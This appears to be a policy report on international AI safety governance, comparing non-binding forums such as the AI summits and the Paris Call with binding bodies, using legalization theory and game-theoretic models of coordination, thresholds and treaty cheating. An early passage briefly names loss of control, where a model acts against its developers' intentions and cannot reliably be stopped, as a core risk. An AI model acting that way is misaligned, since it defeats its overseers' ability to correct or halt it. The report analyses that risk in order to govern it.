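# Non-binding forums and binding bodies in international AI safety governance: which tasks suit which

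## International AI safety work and the bodies that do it

International AI safety governance is the joint attempt by governments, companies and scientists in different countries to manage the dangers of the most capable AI systems. Its present form dates from November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. Three years later, it consists of a series of summits, a network of government testing institutes, a scientific panel and a dialogue at the United Nations, some technical standards, several declarations, and an agreement between the United States and China to warn each other of serious incidents. Very little of this legally binds a state or company to do what it has promised.

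The systems at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. This is close to the definition in the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with narrower systems that could do comparable harm. Because the definition refers to "today's" models, the frontier moves with every new release. New dangers appear there first, but they remain after the frontier has moved on. A model that can help someone make a nerve agent can still do so two years later, when it is far behind the frontier and costs much less to reproduce. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed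 level of performance falls about tenfold every two years.

The international texts focus mainly on three kinds of harm. A model might help someone design or produce a chemical or biological weapon. It might find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them, at a scale that threatens power grids or hospitals. Or its developers might lose control of it, so that it acts against their intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. All three harms cross borders easily. A person in one country can use a model built in a second against victims in a third. Ho and colleagues conclude that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the country that adopts it, because dangerous models can come from abroad. They add that a state that expects large geopolitical gains from fast AI development has a reason to regulate its own companies lightly, whatever it thinks of the risks.

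### Seven tasks

Governing such models across borders involves several tasks, which differ a good deal in what they require of the parties. Seven tasks cover most of what governments and companies have tried.

1. Building shared scientific knowledge. After Bletchley the UK government, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Academics write the report, and a panel of representatives from the summit countries and other partners advises them.

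2. Agreeing methods of measurement. Two laboratories that test one model with different prompts, tools or time limits can get results that nobody can compare. In March 2025 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, adopted a recommendation numbered F.748.44 on how to benchmark foundation models, the large general models on which other products run. Its promoters call it the first international standard of its kind, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

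3. Agreeing formats for disclosure. This concerns how the results reach other people once the testing is over. In November 2026 nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call, which appears in full as the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardized format and to create a public repository for them.

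4. Notifying others of incidents. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com Staff (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, quote both governments' announcements, which differ in little except that Washington writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI".

5. Setting thresholds. A threshold is a stated level of computing power, capability, risk or harm at which a duty begins. The EU AI Act, the European Union's AI statute, contains a well-known one: it presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). Someone must then decide whether a particular model or event has crossed the line, and that decision is a determination. With a count of operations the determination is mostly arithmetic. With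 words like "serious incident" it is a judgement, and the US–China channel has this difficulty already, as the title of EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) indicates.

6. Verifying conduct, which means checking by means other than a party's own word that it is doing what it promised. On the second day at Bletchley, ten countries, the EU and ten companies (counting Google DeepMind apart from Google) recognised the importance of testing the next generation of models together, according to the statement that the UK government (2023) published that day. China had joined the Bletchley Declaration and was not in this smaller group. The statement also pairs governments with the developers in their own countries. A government may learn something about a company that way, but no state gets a means of checking on another.

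7. Enforcing restrictions. The live example is export control. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict the sale to China of certain AI chips and of the machines that make them. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department added rules on remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days later Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, pledged greater cooperation on AI. These controls are real enforcement, but of a restriction that one side imposed on the other. No government yet enforces a safety limit on frontier models to which both the United States and China have agreed.

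The tasks depend on one another. To verify that a model lacks a dangerous capability, an inspector needs an accepted way to measure it, and penalizing someone for crossing a threshold requires first determining that they crossed it. Weak measurement therefore causes problems for enforcement too, and they are usually more serious there.

### How the list relates to two earlier ones

Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new international AI bodies and sorted them into seven institutional models: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building and norm-setting, coordination of policy and regulation, enforcement of standards or restrictions, stabilization and emergency response, international joint research, and distribution of benefits or access. These models do not correspond one-to-one with the seven tasks.

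Shared science has its own model, scientific consensus-building, which is the work of bodies like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that aim to inform policy without prescribing it. One objection in the review is that climate scientists had almost two decades of multilateral assessments before governments set up that panel, and AI has nothing comparable. Measurement and disclosure formats belong partly to norm-setting and partly to regulatory coordination. Incident notification is closest to emergency response, although Maas and Villalobos classify one proposal that includes it, a Global AI Observatory with a standardized incident database, as a scientific body. Verification and enforcement fall under the enforcement model. Thresholds have no model of their own, since a scientific panel might propose them, a political forum endorse them and a regulator apply them.

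The mismatch arises because Maas and Villalobos ask what sort of organisation states might build, while this report asks which jobs need binding decisions. A single organisation can do several jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which they mention as a body with a dual mandate, both promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear material, so these jobs have to be considered separately.

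Ho and colleagues start from eight functions, which brings them closer to the list of tasks. Four concern research and the spread of technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and widening access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety norms and standards, supporting their implementation, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips, data and models. Building consensus corresponds to shared science, monitoring to verification, and control of inputs to one form of enforcement. "Norms and standards" is too broad a category for this report because it combines measurement, disclosure formats and thresholds, and states may agree on how to run a test but disagree on the score at which a company must stop. The eight functions do not include incident notification.

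The seven tasks omit joint research, joint model development and the distribution of access, all of which appear in one or both of the earlier lists. These activities matter, and they may help persuade poorer states to join a regime, but they create or share a good rather than determine how a frontier developer has to behave.

The Ho paper bears on the choice between soft and binding arrangements because it marks which functions each of several goals calls for. For harmonising regulation between countries, it marks only standards and help with implementing them. For managing geopolitical risk factors, such as the pressure on a state to cut corners because it fears losing a race, it marks monitoring and control of inputs as necessary and standards as unnecessary. This is the considered judgement of eleven people, several of them at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, who did not derive it from a comparison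 of cases. If that judgement is right, the same rule about frontier models could need quite different arrangements depending on why states want it. The paper also notes that existing efforts were uneven in 2023. Several bodies were building consensus and writing standards, and a few governments were controlling chips, but there was little implementation support, oversight or certification.

### The forums at the end of 2026

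The AI summits are the most visible part of international AI safety work. The first was at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023, the second in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024 and the third in Paris on 10–11 February 2025. The fourth and latest was in New Delhi. Its official text, in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), is dated 18–19 February 2026, although the wider event lasted all week. The next summit will be in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027* (2026), and the United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028. The Paris Call of November 2026 is a separate document and not part of the series, despite its name.

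The series has changed its subject. At Bletchley, governments wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. The New Delhi declaration is organised around access, skills, energy efficiency and economic growth. It does not mention frontier AI, and its passage on security recognises "industry-led voluntary measures". By 24 February 2026, 91 countries and organisations had joined it (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026), compared with 29 at Bletchley. Both the United States and China endorsed it. The declaration may have lost content in order to gain wide support, or India may simply have had other priorities as host. The Paris Call has detailed language on frontier risk, but only nine governments support it, and the United States and China are not among them.

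| Forum or instrument | Members | Founding date | Binding? | Tasks it attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | United States, Japan, Netherlands, each under its own law | From October 2022 | Yes, on exporters | Enforcement |
| G7 Hiroshima process | G7 states; companies that adopt its code of conduct | May 2023 | No | Disclosure formats |
| AI summit series | 28 countries and the EU at first; 91 endorsers of the latest text | November 2023 | No | Shared science |
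| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 16 companies at launch | May 2024 | No | Thresholds, which each company sets for itself; disclosure |
| EU AI Act | 27 EU states; companies that offer models there | In force August 2024 | Yes | Disclosure, incidents, thresholds, verification, enforcement |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Council of Europe states and others that join | Open for signature September 2024 | Yes, for states that ratify it | None directly; it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
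| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Nine states and the EU at launch | November 2024 | No | Measurement, shared science |
| ITU Recommendation F.748.44 | ITU member states | March 2025 | No | Measurement |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | August 2025 | No | Shared science |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states | August 2025; first met July 2026 | No | None directly; it is a place for discussion |
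| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Two states | September 2026 | No | Incidents |
| Paris Call | Nine states, nine companies | November 2026 | No | Measurement, disclosure, incidents, some verification |

China also has a project of its own for a standing body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025.

The non-binding instruments mostly cover science, measurement, disclosure and incidents. Only states and the EU enforce rules, each under its own law. Thresholds for frontier models come from such laws or from the companies themselves, and the one treaty in the table does not deal with thresholds.

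Politics explains much of this. Stokel-Walker reported that Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy secretary-general of the ITU, told a panel at a UN summit in Geneva in July 2026 that genuinely binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the current climate. Three years earlier, Maas and Villalobos had observed that the United States was moving from treaties towards nonbinding agreements, and that states in general preferred extending existing institutions to founding new ones. But the fact that nonbinding arrangements are politically feasible is not evidence that they work.

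Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks enforcement power. How serious a defect this is may depend on the promise. A company that has agreed to report its test results in a common layout has little to gain from using a different one. But the developers who signed also promised to build mechanisms for shutting their models down, and a company that stood to lose its best product might find reasons to delay using them. The complaint therefore has to be judged separately for each of the seven tasks.

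## What makes an arrangement soft or binding

An agreement can create a legal duty even if it lacks enforcement power, which was CeSIA's complaint about the Paris Call. It can also create one without naming anyone to decide whether a state has broken it. The usual division into "binding" and "non-binding" doesn't capture these differences. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) replaces that division with three scales on which any international arrangement can be placed.

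### Obligation, precision and delegation

Obligation is the degree to which a commitment legally binds a state, so that others can judge its conduct under the rules and procedures of international law. At the weak end, the parties expressly state that they do not intend to be legally bound. The states that signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a European security accord, specified that it was not eligible for registration with the UN as a treaty. Many treaties fall between this and full obligation. The International Monetary Fund's articles require members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain policies, and most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

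A rule is more precise the less room it leaves for reasonable disagreement about what it requires. A legislature that writes "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" settles in advance what counts as a breach. If it writes "do not drive recklessly", a court has to decide afterwards, from the facts, whether the driving was reckless. The EU's computing threshold is precise in the way a speed limit is, while the term "serious incident" leaves room for interpretation, as "recklessly" does.

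Delegation is how much power the parties have given a third party to interpret a rule, apply it, resolve disputes about it or change it. For disputes, the scale runs from plain bargaining through mediation and non-binding arbitration up to courts. Only bodies near the top have authority to settle, meaning the power to decide a disputed question in a way that binds the parties.

Abbott and colleagues leave compliance out of all three definitions so that they can ask whether more law leads to more compliance. They illustrate the possible combinations as follows.

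| Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property |
| High | Low | High | Original competition rules of the European Economic Community |
| High | High | Low | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) |
| High | Low | Low | Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) |
| Low | High | Moderate | Agenda 21, the UN's 1992 plan for sustainable development |
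| Low | Low | Moderate | World Bank |
| Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act; technical standards |
| Low | Low | Low | Group of 7 |

The scales are independent, with one important exception. States will let an agency administer a commitment that is not legally binding, but they almost never give courts or court-like bodies power over one, which is why the table has "moderate" where one might expect "high".

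Delegation also changes the effect of a vague rule. Most of international relations has no court to turn to, so the states that a vague rule is supposed to restrain interpret it themselves. Where a court exists, vagueness gives the court more power. The European competition rules, for example, were mostly quite imprecise, and the European courts and institutions built a detailed body of law out of them. At the 1998 conference that founded the International Criminal Court, the United States asked for clear and specific definitions of each crime because it wanted to avoid a broad delegation to the new court.

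International lawyers mostly keep the two-way division between binding and non-binding agreements, and they treat an agreement as binding if its parties meant it to be. Only a binding agreement lets a state bring a legal claim or use legal remedies when another state breaks it. But the division puts the Vienna ozone convention in the same class as the WTO agreement, although only the WTO has a tribunal to hear complaints.

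In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) use "soft law" only for non-binding promises that create expectations about future conduct and non-binding statements that inform how states understand a binding rule. Some writers also apply the term to treaties that are vague or that delegate little. The narrower usage is more common, and it avoids using one term for three different weaknesses: lack of binding force, vagueness and limited delegation.

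### Legal force and the power to settle

World trade law had binding rules long before it had a reliable way to settle disputes over them. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, any member, including the one accused, could block a dispute from going forward. Under the WTO, a ruling stood unless the members rejected it unanimously. Guzman and Meyer report 452 complaints in the 46 years of the GATT, or about 10 a year, and 279 in the first eight years of the WTO, or about 35 a year. Trade rules and membership also grew in that period, so the new procedure cannot explain the whole increase.

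The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is a purer case because it is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. A state that suspected another of cheating could cite the treaty, but the treaty created no body to rule on the accusation.

A body without legal force can still settle a question. The International Olympic Committee is a private organization that states do not directly control, yet its choice of host city is final. Governments that competed for the Games and lost do not hold rival Games, because there would be no point. By contrast, a developer whose model has failed a danger test could earn a great deal by releasing the model anyway. Whether a body can settle a question without legal force therefore depends heavily on what the losing side stands to gain by ignoring the decision.

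### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first AI treaty meant to legally bind states, and is a good test of how much the word "binding" conveys. The 46 member states of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, drafted it with the EU and other states.

The treaty requires its parties to ensure that the use of AI systems respects seven principles, among them human dignity, transparency and accountability. People affected by a system must get enough information to challenge its decisions, and a way to complain to an authority. Parties must also ensure that risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law are assessed repeatedly, and must take "sufficient" measures in response.

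These obligations are real, but they leave parties a lot of discretion. A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security. The treaty also excludes national defence, and it excludes research and development unless the testing of a system may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of what a frontier developer does before release would probably count as research and development. For private companies, a party may either accept the treaty's provisions directly or take "other measures". According to the declarations in the Dutch government's treaty-database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the main obligations to private actors, the EU will rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine promises other appropriate measures. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025)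 expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effectiveness.

Delegation is low too. A Conference of the Parties, made up of the parties' own officials, would determine how far they are implementing the treaty, issue findings and recommendations, and interpret the text. But Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) points out that it is neither a court nor a sanctioning authority. The treaty therefore resembles the 1985 ozone convention on the three scales, with high obligation, low precision and low delegation.

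The first binding AI treaty carries high obligation, but by 23 October 2026, more than two years after it opened for signature, it was not yet in force for anyone. Twenty states and the EU had signed, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU's does not count toward those three because it is not a member state. According to LexBlog, the treaty then enters into force only after a further three months.

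Signing has some legal effect, because the general law of treaties requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. It also has a reputational benefit. Portfolio reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a treaty but for now works mainly as a signal. A more precise agreement can follow, as it did in the ozone regime, which began with an equally general convention and added the Montreal Protocol two years later. But a protocol on frontier models would need states that want one, and the present text gives little sign that they do.

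### Why states choose soft law

The usual first argument for soft law is that it can be agreed faster. Work on the Council of Europe's treaty started in 2019, whereas governments at Bletchley agreed their declaration at a two-day meeting. Soft law also lets a state keep more of its sovereignty, since no foreign judge can rule on its conduct. It helps when nobody knows how a technology will develop and states are wary of committing to rules that may turn out badly. It also makes compromise easier among parties that want different things, because each can join without accepting everything the others want.

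These advantages are real, but hard law can offer them too. Abbott and colleagues describe vague rules combined with a strong court or agency as a common and effective response to uncertainty, and that combination is hard law. The Council of Europe's treaty is binding, but it offers a choice on private companies as a compromise. On speed, Guzman and Meyer doubt that the burden of ratification explains much about why states choose soft law. Many governments face no serious legislative check on treaties, and an American president can make some binding agreements without the Senate. They are also unconvinced that cautious states prefer soft law because it is safer, since a state that can easily leave an agreement has to accept that its partners can too.

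Guzman and Meyer find it puzzling that soft law is so popular. Two large companies would seldom negotiate a contract for months and then declare it unenforceable, but states often do this with their agreements, even on subjects as important as how much capital banks must hold. Guzman and Meyer offer four explanations, which apply to different parts of AI governance.

A **focal point** is a solution that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it. If nobody will want to depart from the agreed rule later, the legal form hardly affects compliance, so the parties can choose whichever form is more convenient. Officials who know the subject can often conclude a soft agreement without the internal procedures that a treaty requires. For example, 27 members harmonize their ship inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control. Testing institutes that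 agree on how to run and report an evaluation are in much the same position as those port authorities. The same reasoning applies to measurement methods, disclosure formats, and the practical side of incident notification, such as who calls whom and what a report contains. Guzman and Meyer warn that states may still want a treaty if they suspect that someone's incentives will change.

States may prefer a soft agreement to a treaty because it limits their joint losses if one of them breaks it. A company that breaks a contract usually pays damages, so the other side receives what the company loses. Guzman (2003) argues in *The Design of International Agreements* that sanctions between states seldom work this way. A state that breaks its word loses reputation, but its partner gains none. Retaliation, such as tariffs, hurts both sides. A treaty's heavier sanctions deter more violations than those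 of a soft agreement, but they also cause larger joint losses when a state breaks the treaty anyway.

Guzman and Meyer make the argument in words, and it reduces to a short inequality. Let p be the chance of circumstances in which a treaty would prevent a violation that a soft agreement would not, and q the chance of circumstances in which a party would violate either one. G is the joint benefit that a violation destroys. S and H are the joint losses from the sanctions that follow when a party breaks a soft agreement or a treaty. The parties do better with soft law when

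q × (H − S) > p × (G + S).

With invented figures of G = 10, S = 1, H = 5, p = 5% and q = 20%, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 0.55, so soft law is better. If a violation destroys 100 instead of 10, the right side rises to 5.05 and the treaty is much better.

This explanation suits incident notification fairly well. A government will sometimes keep an incident secret for security reasons whatever it has signed, and in those cases a treaty would add a penalty without producing a report. The explanation also helps explain why states avoid binding commitments on verification and enforcement, but it is a poor justification for avoiding them where the possible harm is very large. The calculation also includes only the parties' own gains and losses, though a frontier model could do much of its damage in countries outside the agreement.

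**Amendment by leading states.** Guzman and Meyer call this use of soft law the delegation theory, although it involves no court or agency. Formal amendment usually requires unanimity, so one state can hold up a change that would benefit everyone. If the rule is soft, a leading state can openly depart from it with modest consequences and invite others to follow. Guzman and Meyer expect states to choose soft law when the rules may become outdated, renegotiation may fail, and one state or a small group can set the new expectation.

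Their example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 45 states with non-binding guidelines on nuclear exports. The group formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, and its guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. In 2005–2006 the United States negotiated a deal to allow this trade without consulting the group first. Other members heavily criticized this, but in September 2008 the group allowed the trade.

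Methods of measurement fit this explanation because tests for AI models go out of date quickly, and anyone who builds a better test can start using it. Thresholds fit it only in part. They also need frequent revision, but if revision is easy, a leading state could raise a threshold that its own companies were about to cross. Guzman and Meyer concede that other states may accept a change that leaves them worse off if the alternative is no cooperation at all. They also note that cooperation can break down when several states each push their own amendment, which the United States and China could easily do with AI.

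**Non-binding interpretation of binding rules.** A ruling of an international court normally binds only the states in the case, and the views of many expert committees bind nobody. Both still influence what other states think a treaty requires. Guzman and Meyer call this international common law. In 1994 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Tasmania's laws against sodomy breached the main treaty on civil and political rights. A year later it raised the same concern about laws in the United States, which had never accepted the procedure used in the Tasmanian case. States that want stricter rules can use such a body to get around states that would veto them. However, they lose some control over the rules, and a body that goes too far may drive states out of the treaty.

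This would suit determinations, such as a panel's opinion on whether an event was a "serious incident". But it requires a binding rule to interpret, and the United States and China share no such rule on frontier models. The Council of Europe's Conference of the Parties might one day do this for its own treaty, which concerns human rights.

None of the four explanations is needed for shared science, because a report on current knowledge contains no promise about conduct that a state could break.

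### The objection that soft law is not law

Legal positivists, who identify law by its source, object to the whole category of soft law. Prosper Weil wrote in 1983 that obligations below the level of law "are neither 'soft law' nor 'hard law': They are simply not law at all." In part of the fuller passage, which Guzman quotes, Weil proposes reserving the term "soft law" for rules that are imprecise and not really compelling. By that definition, the Council of Europe's treaty is a good candidate for soft law once it is in force, and the Paris Call is not law of any kind.

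Guzman argues that the boundary between binding and non-binding agreements looks less sharp when judged by its practical effect. Treaties often have no enforcement mechanism, and states often care about breaking non-binding promises, so sanctions cannot distinguish the two. He thinks one can say only that breaking a binding agreement has worse consequences for a state, other things being equal. Guzman and Meyer add the example of advisory opinions from the International Court of Justice, which bind no state. After the court's 2004 opinion on Israel's barrier in the West Bank, the UN General Assembly called on Israel to meet its obligations as the court had set them out. They argue that this practice would make no sense if everything non-binding were mere politics.

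A positivist can accept most of this, since a rule may influence behaviour without being law. Israel dismissed the opinion as politically motivated. The reply is strongest where a non-binding text interprets a binding one, but the declarations on frontier AI mostly have no binding rule behind them. They depend on the expectations their promises create. A government that catches another ignoring such a promise can protest, publish what it knows or stop cooperating, but it has no legal claim.

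## Coordination, disagreement and cheating

The lack of a legal claim does little harm if no government would ever want to break the promise, as in the case Guzman and Meyer's focal points cover. The other cases are easier to tell apart with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the tables below, two states, A and B, have two options each. The first number in a cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are made up, and mostly only their order matters. A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither state could do better by changing only its own choice.

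### Two formats for an incident report

Suppose A and B have agreed to tell each other about serious AI incidents and now need a format for the reports. Neither cares which format they use, but an office whose staff and software are set up for one format can't use reports in another.

| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses format 1** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses format 2** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

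This is a coordination problem. Both matching pairs are equilibria, because a state that switches alone cuts its own payoff from 3 to 0. The states need only a focal point, such as a form both already know, and neither then has to monitor the other.

In *Coordination and Collaboration* (1982), reprinted in *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), Stein calls such arrangements self-enforcing, by which he means that a state that departs from the rule hurts itself at once, before anyone retaliates. One of his examples is air traffic control. Every flight control centre must have enough English speakers on duty to direct pilots who don't know the local language. A pilot who never leaves French airspace can use only French, and a Mexican pilot can speak Spanish to controllers in Madrid, but English is always available.

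### Two thresholds for testing

Now suppose both states want developers to test powerful models before release, and want a common threshold for this duty because developers could otherwise move to the laxer country. A's companies train the largest models, so A prefers a high threshold, while B prefers a low one.

| | B adopts the high threshold | B adopts the low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts the high threshold** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
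| **A adopts the low threshold** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

Game theorists call this distributive disagreement the Battle of the Sexes, after a couple who want to holiday together but can't agree on the mountains or the beach. There are again two equilibria. If the states settle on the high threshold, B will still wish they had chosen the low one, but its payoff would drop from 2 to 1 if it adopted the low one alone. The states therefore have reason to keep to whichever rule they choose, and making it legally binding adds little. Choosing the rule is harder, so a body with authority to settle the question could be very useful even if it couldn't punish anyone, much as the Olympic committee is when several cities want the Games.

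Stein uses the example of two cars reaching a junction at the same moment to describe two kinds of rule for deciding which goes first. One kind depends on who the drivers are, so Cadillacs drive on and Volkswagens wait. He calls this "coordination for the powerful" because the same driver wins every time. The other kind depends on circumstance, so the car on the right goes first and each driver ideally wins about half the time. A threshold body that applied published criteria to whichever model came next would be closer to the second kind of rule, but it would have to choose criteria that did not simply single out one country's companies.

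Without such a body, powerful states usually get the standard they prefer. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) summarises a 1991 article in which Stephen Krasner argued this from the history of global communications. States negotiating a standard often agree that any standard is better than none, but disagree about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of arrangements in which no state can do better without another doing worse. A powerful state can keep others out of the negotiation, dictate the rules, or move first and leave the others to adapt. It can also use threats and promises on other subjects to change what the others stand to gain. The EU's computing threshold looks like a case of moving first, because a company that wants to sell its models in Europe has to take account of it whatever its own government prefers.

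A state that breaks a rule of this kind does so openly, because it wants to force the other side to switch and a secret departure would not do that. Inspectors therefore have little to look for. But this applies only to the choice of threshold. If testing delays a release by months, and B can't see whether A's developers have run the tests, A might adopt the agreed threshold and quietly let them skip the testing.

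Problems can also change type over time. For many years, allocating radio frequencies was a coordination problem: countries took whatever frequency was free and registered it with an international board. As the band filled up, some poorer countries risked getting none. They came to prefer a jammed frequency, which the other broadcaster might eventually abandon, to having no frequency, and they called for planned allocation instead. The same could happen to an AI standard that is easy to accept while developers lose nothing by following it.

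### A promise of restraint

In an enforcement problem, each state gains by breaking a rule it wants the other to keep. Suppose states A and B promise not to train models above a certain capability until they have better safeguards.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cheats** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If B complies, A gets 4 by cheating and 3 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 2 by cheating and 1 by complying. A therefore does better by cheating in either case. The same is true of B, so they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3. The states need a way to detect cheating and a sanction that makes it unprofitable. Naming a rule and choosing it fairly won't help. Stein points out that such agreements have to define cheating explicitly and provide for monitoring, as the American and Soviet arms treaties did. The International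 Coffee Agreement, whose members all had a reason to sell more than their share, did the same.

When one state cheats on an agreement, the usual sanction is for the other to stop complying too. Whether this is enough to deter cheating depends on how quickly the cheating is discovered. Suppose two states choose whether to comply in each period, with no fixed end, and each follows a policy called grim trigger, complying until it discovers that the other has cheated and then cheating in every later period. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff next period, and let L be the number of periods before a state discovers cheating.

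A state that always complies gets 3 in every period, which is worth 3 / (1 − δ) in total. A state that starts to cheat gets 4 for L periods and 2 in every period after that, worth

[4 × (1 − δ^L) + 2 × δ^L] / (1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 2 × δ^L, which simplifies to

δ^L ≥ 0.5.

With a discount factor of 0.9, detection must come within six periods, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. With a factor of 0.8, it must come within three.

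The 0.5 is the gain from cheating undetected (4 − 3) divided by the cheater's loss when the other side responds (4 − 2). If a secret lead is worth more, so that cheating alone yields 7, the fraction rises to 4/5, and at a discount factor of 0.9 the states have only two periods to detect cheating. If the lead is permanent, so that the cheater still gets 3 per period after being detected, the fraction is 1 and even a one-period lag is too long. Inspection can therefore support an agreement only while the other side can still respond in a way that leaves the cheater worse off than complying.

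Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same kind of condition in continuous time. He adds that lopsided deals between equally powerful states are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has more reason to cheat.

Stein doubts that repetition does much to help states cooperate, because the conditions it requires seldom hold in international politics. This is partly because states can disappear and so cannot treat the game as endless, and partly because the stakes are so high that fear of exploitation drives them to cheat. Fearon is less worried that the game might end, since this causes little trouble as long as the players don't know for certain when the last round will be. High stakes seem the more serious difficulty for frontier AI.

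The prisoner's dilemma has also had far more attention than it deserves as a general model of cooperation. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, warned political scientists against treating it as the only collective action problem. Lawyers were slow to follow. Shaffer and Pollack cite Richard McAdams's search of a legal database, which found more than 3,000 articles mentioning the prisoner's dilemma and 75 mentioning the Battle of the Sexes. A reader of that literature could easily conclude that international agreements fail mainly because they lack inspectors and penalties.

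### Why patience makes bargaining harder

Fearon objects to sorting issues into one game or another. There are always many ways to write a treaty, so states first have to bargain over which version to adopt and then enforce it. A negotiation on frontier models would probably resemble the game in the threshold table first and the one in the restraint table afterwards.

The two stages pull in opposite directions. States that care a lot about the future are easier to hold to a deal, because they fear losing its later benefits. But they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, since they will live with those terms for longer. Fearon models the bargaining as a war of attrition in which two deals are possible and each side waits for the other to give in. If nobody gives in at once, the average delay works out as

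D / [r × (g_A + g_B)],

where r is the discount rate, D is how much better the preferred deal is than the other one, and g_A and g_B are what each state would gain by accepting its worse deal instead of having none.

In Fearon's own example, g is 5 for each state, D is 1 and r is 10% a year. The average delay is then one year, and the states agree within a year about 63% of the time. In the threshold table, D is 2 and each g is 1, so the average delay is ten years at the same discount rate and 20 years at 5%. If a period in the restraint game is a year, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 lengthens the tolerable detection lag from six years to 13. More patient states can therefore tolerate slower detection, but they may take twice as long to agree on what to inspect.

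Fearon recognises that his model is crude. It allows only two deals, whereas real negotiators can often split the difference or settle on an obvious compromise. If they can make any offer, whether patience still causes delay depends on what each side knows about the other, and theory gives no single answer. The mechanism still matters for the choice between soft and binding law. Shaffer and Pollack infer from it that enforceable hard law may make bargaining harder by extending the future at stake, whereas soft law makes bargaining easier but enforcement harder. That is a reason to keep the instrument soft and easy to revise when states would observe a threshold without enforcement, but a much weaker one when they would be tempted to cheat.

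Fearon also expects states not to bargain seriously over deals they think nobody could enforce. They may talk about how to make monitoring feasible, sign something vague for political purposes, or not negotiate at all. Quick agreement on a declaration about frontier AI is therefore poor evidence that governments have overcome their differences, because they may have seen little in the text worth disputing.

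### When one state wants no rule

A small change to the restraint table produces a deadlock, in which state A prefers a race without limits to a rule that limits both states, perhaps because it expects to win.

| | B accepts restraint | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts restraint** | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A refuses** | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |

B's payoffs are the same as before. A's payoff from mutual restraint has fallen from 3 to 2, and its payoff from mutual refusal has risen from 2 to 3. Neither perfect inspection nor a fair way of choosing among rules would help, because A doesn't want any of the rules. A will agree to restraint only if its interests or beliefs change, or if B compensates it.

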